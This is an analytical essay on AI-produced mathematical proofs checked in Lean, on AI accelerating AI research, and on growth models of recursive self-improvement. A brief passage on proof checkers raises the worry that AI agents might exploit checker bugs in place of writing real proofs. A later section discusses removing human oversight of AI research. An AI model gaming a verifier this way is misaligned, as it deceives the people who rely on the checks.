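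Until very recently, writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), but AI has changed that. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was the last to be formalised from a list of 100 that had served as a benchmark for 20 years, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who wrote *FLT*, had been working on a formal proof of the same theorem by a different route.

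Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so a mistake in the statement can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so $(3-5)+5$ equals 5. Lean would also accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 2.

The code may also prove less than the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, but never said that the code covered everything. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims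 to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4.

A careful check therefore has several parts. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds:

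- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any gap left to be filled later, which Lean allows, would appear as an extra axiom. One of the checkers processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes, at about 10,000 lines a second.

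Mathematicians use several checkers because any one of them may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that AI models helped people find in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. It also describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone asked it to. One response was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. With such tools, a mistake is more likely to be in the formal statement than in the proof.

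### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ is an external force. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems.

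The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. A and B say that with no external force, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. C and D say that in those two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a shrinking, stretching vortex whose speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite.

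One can choose any velocity $u$ that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force $f$ that produces it, but $f$ usually blows up too. The hard part is to find a flow for which the terms in the equation all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already come close. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but their force was not smooth enough for the prize. OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The proof didn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no force at all. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, showed that it can. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,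 2026) points out that this is a stronger result.

#### What people decided and what the agents did

OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and on 1 September it began running groups of agents on all the open problems and some easier questions. It gave different groups different versions of each problem. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

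Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours then solved one of the easier questions, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no external force. OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and later switched them to a further-trained version of the model. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the most useful insights and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

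OpenAI gives totals of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work. Dividing them among 10,000 agents and 88 hours gives a rough share for each:

| | Total | Per agent | Per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2.7 million | 270 | 3 |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million | 150,000 |

These shares are probably too high, since the totals may include other groups, and the hourly figures assume that every agent ran from start to finish. The ratio of tokens to messages doesn't depend on either assumption. Agents wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, so they mostly worked alone and reported occasionally.

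The mathematics came from the agents and the papers they could read, while people directed the research. Choosing which problem to concentrate on was a large part of the achievement, because the same system had not solved the other Millennium problems when OpenAI moved its agents away from them.

Whether OpenAI made that choice independently is disputed. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of his and Alpöge's progress on the forced Euler equations and adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method, but its Euler proof is completely different. The company says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before the pair released it, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data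 from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

People contributed less to at least one of the October results. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows exponentially in $n$ on the hardest cases, so adding some fixed number of variables always doubles the work. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core idea with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers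 posted simpler proofs within days.

The Riemann hypothesis, which gives the tightest possible control over how many primes there are up to a given size, was proved in a different way. Alpöge worked on it with Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified setting and found the right situation to try it in. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, chaining together a construction called a theta lift $\sqrt{X}$ times to study the numbers up to $X$, which means a thousand times for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to find this astonishing.

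According to a comparison by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. So an expert still chose the direction for the hardest problem of the year. We don't know whether that was necessary, since nobody has reported how far Claude gets on the problem without Alpöge.

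The proof also came about nine years earlier than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected. A week before, their forecast was around 2035, and in July it was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that some of those predictions were probably out of date, but an error that large on a question with such a clear answer suggests that people underestimate how fast AI improves at tasks a computer can check.

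No person has read the proof, which would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians have yet to extract from the code most of what they hope to learn from the proof.

### Model, numbers or checker

Forecasters would benefit from knowing how much of this success came from better models, from running thousands of agents, and from the checker. An ablation answers that kind of question by removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it performs. DeepMind published ablations for AlphaEvolve, which did worse without the evolving database of programs, without detailed context in its prompts, or with only a small language model. Every version kept the automatic scoring, so these ablations don't measure what the checker contributed.

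OpenAI's announcement reports no run with fewer agents, with an older model or without communication. It says the groups varied in size but not how often groups of each size succeeded, which would have given a rough scaling curve. The Euler and Navier–Stokes results can't be used to estimate one, because the larger group had a harder problem, a better model for part of the time, and the smaller group's proof to start from.

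Some indirect evidence suggests that the model mattered most. A hundred agents were enough for the Euler equations, a single prompt for most of the October results, and one mathematician with Claude for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also launched its effort because a new model had done far better than earlier ones on its benchmarks. Running many agents may still let a model solve a problem that would otherwise have to wait for its successor.

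The proof checker may have played little part in finding the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra formalised the proof after the agents had found it. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the agents also used Lean during the search. If they didn't, they spent 88 hours sorting good ideas from bad using their own judgement and whatever calculations they ran. That would be more encouraging for fields without a proof checker than AlphaProof's success, which depended on Lean at every step. However, the agents may have acquired that judgement by training on answers that a program could check.

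### Collectives of agents

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, one of which is through collectives of AGI agents. This route relies partly on advantages that such agents have over people. Copies of one model can have exactly the same goal, and a central agent could communicate with every member directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management.

Sharing results can make a large group far more capable than the same agents working separately. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding each one in the time available. The chance that one agent finds all ten is one in $10^{20}$, so even 10,000 separate attempts would almost certainly fail. But if 10,000 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them finds a given result is $1 - 0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is practically 100 percent, so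 the group will almost certainly have all ten.

Sharing results works only if the agents can recognise a correct one. If each shared result had a 5 percent chance of containing an unnoticed error, ten results would all be right only 60 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues mention a related danger, in which one persuasive but mistaken agent convinces the others in turn. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a group can check any doubtful step formally.

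The gain in speed also depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If a fraction $s$ of it does, $n$ agents finish sooner than one agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

With $s$ = 5 percent, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 are only about 20 times as fast.

Researchers have only begun to measure how real groups of agents improve with size. Genewein and colleagues cite studies of "multi-agent scaling laws", which find that the trade-off between finishing sooner and using more tokens in total depends on how well the task divides and how the group is organised. Capability might grow in proportion to the size of the group, or faster. In human groups, much of the benefit comes from specialists who know different things, whereas today's agents are often copies of one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think the gains so far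 often come from working in parallel, and consider it an open question whether identical models can produce much more than that.

Different groups of OpenAI's agents pursued different approaches, but people told them to do so and arranged the exchange between groups. The run was also much smaller than the human organisation in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which has tens of thousands of experts working for a decade, or at least 100,000 years of work in total. If all 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. An agent may get much more done in an hour than a person on this kind of task, but the run covered only one problem.

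Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars. If running costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a $4 million run will cost about $1,000 in six years.

### Ord's objection

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argued in August that proof is only the latest part of mathematics to be automated. Eminent mathematicians once spent something like half their working lives on arithmetic, until calculators took it over, and software later took over much of algebra. Ord places choosing good questions and opening new fields above proof.

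There are too many possible mathematical statements for a machine to choose questions by trying them all. A line of 60 characters drawn from 50 symbols allows about $10^{102}$ combinations, so a machine that settled a million statements a second would never reach the interesting ones. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. There is no good benchmark for this skill, so there is no obvious reward to train on.

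Ord also suggests measuring a question's value by how much of the result's information it contains. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the final theorem except one bit, the answer. But a request for a proof contains very little of the total when the proof is long. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and its proof takes 17 million lines. Counting bits doesn't show which part of the work was difficult.

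The history of new fields is better evidence. The ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and Ord thinks someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon. Yet no one thought of them for two thousand years. Skill at proving theorems evidently didn't lead people to new concepts quickly, and it may not lead machines to them quickly either.

Ord wrote before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but most of the objection still applies because both problems were old. The proofs do weaken the sharp distinction between proving and asking. As Pagel describes, AI systems propose a strategy and break a problem into smaller claims, and a long proof is impossible without choosing those claims well. Claude's chain of theta lifts also looks like a new method, and Ord counts new methods among the other important kinds of mathematical work. Asking a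 good question without a famous theorem to aim for is a further step.

Some mathematicians expect AI to take that step too. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that systems "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics" will arrive soon. Ord accepts that this could happen quickly, so he and Litt differ mainly over how much to infer from progress in proof alone.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, gives a different reason for people to keep choosing the questions. He argues that even if machines proposed better questions, only people can decide what matters to people. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly contrasts a "checklist" of major problems with open-ended progress that depends on human purposes. Both arguments are about who should direct mathematics and would hold however capable AI became,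 so they don't count against superintelligence.

Ord's version is a claim about ability, which researchers could test with a model trained only on old texts, like the one Hassabis proposed for physics. They could ask the model for a short list of mathematical questions worth studying and count how many later led to productive work. The ability to pick a few promising questions also matters in AI research, where each experiment can cost far more than checking a proof.

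## AI systems that do AI research

Discoveries in AI research, unlike most new theorems, often help people build better AI systems. If AI systems take over that research, each improvement can help produce the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the idea is a modern form of I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to design better machines would bring an "intelligence explosion".

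Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even fully automated research may not lead to one if improvements get harder to find, or if the work depends on something AI can't supply, such as more chips.

People also use the term in different ways. According to a note by two of the economists for METR (2026), some apply it to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, which already exists. Others reserve it for research done without people, or for faster-than-exponential growth. For forecasting, the strength of the feedback matters more than the name.

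### Three ways to improve the next system

AI can improve its successors through better code and designs, better training data, and a better division of labour.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up by a factor of 52.

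Models improve training data by writing problems, solving them and grading the solutions, as in Absolute Zero. In 2025 Weston and Foerster already described synthetic data and AI judges as standard in building frontier models, while AI that rewrites its own code and architecture was still at an early stage.

In an Anthropic project from April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured results on a scale from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring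 rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used only the first channel and did not retrain its language model. A frontier developer can use all three channels and also train a new model.

### A growth model

Let $S$ be the level of a developer's software, meaning how much useful AI work it gets from a given number of chips, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. A standard model of innovation gives the growth rate of $S$ as

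$$g = c\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The return to labour, $\lambda$, is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the staff raises the pace by 52 percent. The exponent $\beta$ sets how fast ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same staff make progress 29 percent more slowly each time $S$ doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

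With these values, a company that relies on people needs 1.78 times as many researchers after each doubling of $S$ just to keep up its pace. But once AI does the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour from the same chips. $L$ then grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g = c\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The company gets twice as much labour, which is more than the 1.78 times required, so progress accelerates. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the company needs 2.38 times as much labour after each doubling but gets only twice as much, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

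| | $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | Same length | 7% longer |
| First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| Next ten doublings | 1.9 years | 5 years | 13.9 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years. That can't happen in reality, so the formula has to fail at some point. In the last case, progress never stops but keeps slowing.

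The cases differ little at first. After two years, a developer has completed between four and five doublings in the first case and between three and four in the last. Since measurements of AI ability are noisy, it would be hard to tell from two years of data which case applies.

#### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replaces labour, $L$, with $L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$, where $E$ is the compute available for research. If $E$ stays fixed, the return to labour in the first case drops from 0.6 to 0.33. Each doubling then takes about 13 percent longer than the last instead of 7 percent less time, so the explosion no longer happens.

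In practice, $E$ is growing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that compute triples each year, which by this formula raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labour doesn't change. So a developer could still see progress accelerate, but only while its supply of chips kept growing.

The formula may also overstate how easily labour can replace experiments. It implies that a company with half the compute could keep up its pace with 1.76 times the labour. But if every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra labour eventually adds nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but two reasonable versions of their model gave opposite answers.

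*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. If a company takes three months to train a new model and put it to work, it can complete at most four such rounds a year, however fast its researchers think. Improvements to the tools around a model can take effect sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is today. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at the threshold. They say the figure has been rising, so self-sustaining acceleration in the near future is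 still possible under their model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

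METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is a comparison of how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5–2.8) |
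| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row depends on assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure in the third row could mean that the index understates Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

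Some acceleration looks likely, since even the lowest of these figures is above 1. It also surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Anthropic made relatively slow progress just before October 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive.

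#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. For example, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would add 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

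Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. This experimental compute is separate from the compute for training runs that METR ruled out. Tadepalli calculates that counting it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. A forecaster should still treat gains from software and gains from chips separately, because a developer can copy its software immediately but may wait years for more chips.

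METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So in October 2026, AI was mostly speeding up people's research rather than replacing it.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is one of the conclusions outsiders can't check.

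METR could at least disclose where the redactions mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions. It also had access to information Anthropic had not published. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

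The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed if the pace doubles from its earlier level and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

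### The companies' own measures

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few percent in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to estimate the real gain with a simple model. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5} = 2.83$ times the research output per person. If AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy, as Kwa's rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment suggests, the gain falls to about 2.1. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain of 2.83 in labour makes research only 1.77 times as fast ($2.83^{0.55}$), because the compute for experiments hasn't changed. To double the speed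 of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

Surveys give higher figures but are less reliable. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that AI made them four times as productive. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People often speed up tasks that weren't worth much, such as making extra charts. They can misjudge their own speed too. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

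*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites two newer measures. Anthropic reported that by August Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 a day each to more than $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures spending, not research output, but a company is unlikely to keep paying that much for work it considers worthless.

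### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The inference has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
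2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure must be higher still, perhaps 10.

The first step is sound, but its result depends on how much algorithms contributed to earlier progress. If their share was $f$, they now have to improve $1 + 1/f$ times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if the share was a half, and 2.5 times if it was two-thirds. Kaplan's statement that algorithms account for most of the growth in ability supports the lower figure.

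The second step is much less certain. If the required speedup in algorithms is 2.5 times and the exponent for labour is 0.5, the researchers have to be 6.25 times as productive. An exponent of 0.7 lowers that figure to 3.7, and an exponent of 0.3 raises it to 21. With the exponent at 0.5, the figure also falls to 3.1 if Anthropic has twice as much compute for experiments as the old trend would have given it, which is Tadepalli's point again.

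The result of the third step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose fast progress has made Anthropic's software three times as good as it would have been on the old trend. The 6.25 then rises to about 10 if $\beta = 0.2$, which matches Cotra's figure, and to 19 if $\beta = 0.5$.

Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess within a range from about 3 to 20. Cotra notes that it agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as fast. But these figures come from emoji polls on Slack, which METR treats as very loose evidence. The polls also used a less demanding definition than Cotra's, in which a tenfold gain means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee think, read, talk and do everything else ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the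 same strict definition as Cotra, under which Greenblatt thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, the more extra labour it took to double the pace of progress the first time, the weaker the feedback is. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of progress, doubling the pace again would take about five times as much labour as now, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year, which may be enough to supply that labour. But Cotra points out that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person, and the same is probably true of AI copies. Superintelligence within a year is possible on these numbers, but they don't show that it is the most likely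 outcome.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics.

Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has not shown that it can ask good questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling conjectures helps them little unless it leads to new ideas. An AI company mainly wants training to work better and will use a trick that nobody understands. Patel also thinks that many advances combine known ideas. He cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

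This is a good argument about what companies want, but it doesn't address how they check what they get. A proof checker can process even a very long proof in minutes and almost never accepts a false one. To check an idea for training, a developer has to train a model, usually a small one, and hope the result holds for a large one. Claude scored 97 percent on the supervision project's own measure, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to production models.

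Suppose that one idea in a hundred helps, and that every good idea passes small experiments, along with 5 percent of the useless ones. Only 17 percent of the ideas that pass are then good. A developer can identify these by testing at full size, but each test costs as much as a frontier training run, so the developer can't afford many. Faster AI agents produce more ideas but don't make full-size tests cheaper.

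#### The case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive technical figures bring sharply diminishing returns, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

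This last point agrees with the growth model, in which labour has to keep rising because ideas get harder to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up for a while and then depends on people with ladders again. A better robot would reach higher, so whether research keeps speeding up depends on whether agents improve faster than the easier discoveries run out.

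Naam's estimate is harder to accept. His feedback chart links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that the feedback would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Such a large disagreement suggests that nobody knows the strength well. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later makes it harder to argue that progress isn't accelerating at all, though it doesn't show runaway acceleration.

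#### Research judgement

If experiments are scarce, choosing which to run matters more. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It gave each model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared the model's proposal with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's proposals won 51 percent of these comparisons, and those of Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 percent.

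Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, which gave the models an advantage. In 127 other moments when the person's choice was strong, the models chose better only about 20 percent of the time. So the models are improving at small decisions, but in early 2026 a good researcher's best decisions were still usually better than theirs. Nobody has published a similar test for larger decisions, such as which line of research to fund for a year.

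Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only choose directions and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more work. But if the decisions that stay with people used to take 10 percent of a project's time, the project can't finish more than ten times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit, since people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

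### People in the loop

Weston and Foerster propose keeping people involved in AI research. Developers would train and test AI for its skill at working with researchers, as they trained it to write code. The skills would include finding the weaknesses of current systems, designing benchmarks and experiments, and working out why an experiment failed. People would also learn from the work and could change its direction at every step.

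Major advances, such as AlexNet, combined new data with new methods and came after many dead ends. AI that helped people work through the dead ends would speed up the search for the next advance. Anthropic's results fit this account well for now, because Claude is strong at running experiments and people are better at choosing them.

The argument that people and AI do research faster together becomes weaker as AI's judgement improves. Once a model chooses experiments as well as people do, waiting for their approval only slows the work, and a company in a race will be tempted to stop asking for it. The argument that joint research is safer doesn't depend on who has better judgement, since people can correct a mistake in an AI system's goals only if they are still involved.

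### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also choose to move more slowly than the technology allows. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and gave AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Earlier that year, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, because the main effect would be to change who leads.

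An agreement to pause AI development would be hard to verify. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. A credible agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

If the agreement capped the size of training runs, developers could still look for better algorithms with smaller experiments. Tadepalli instead favours restricting compute for research. In the growth model with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, freezing that compute is enough to make progress slow down rather than accelerate. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work that runs on the same chips, such as serving customers.
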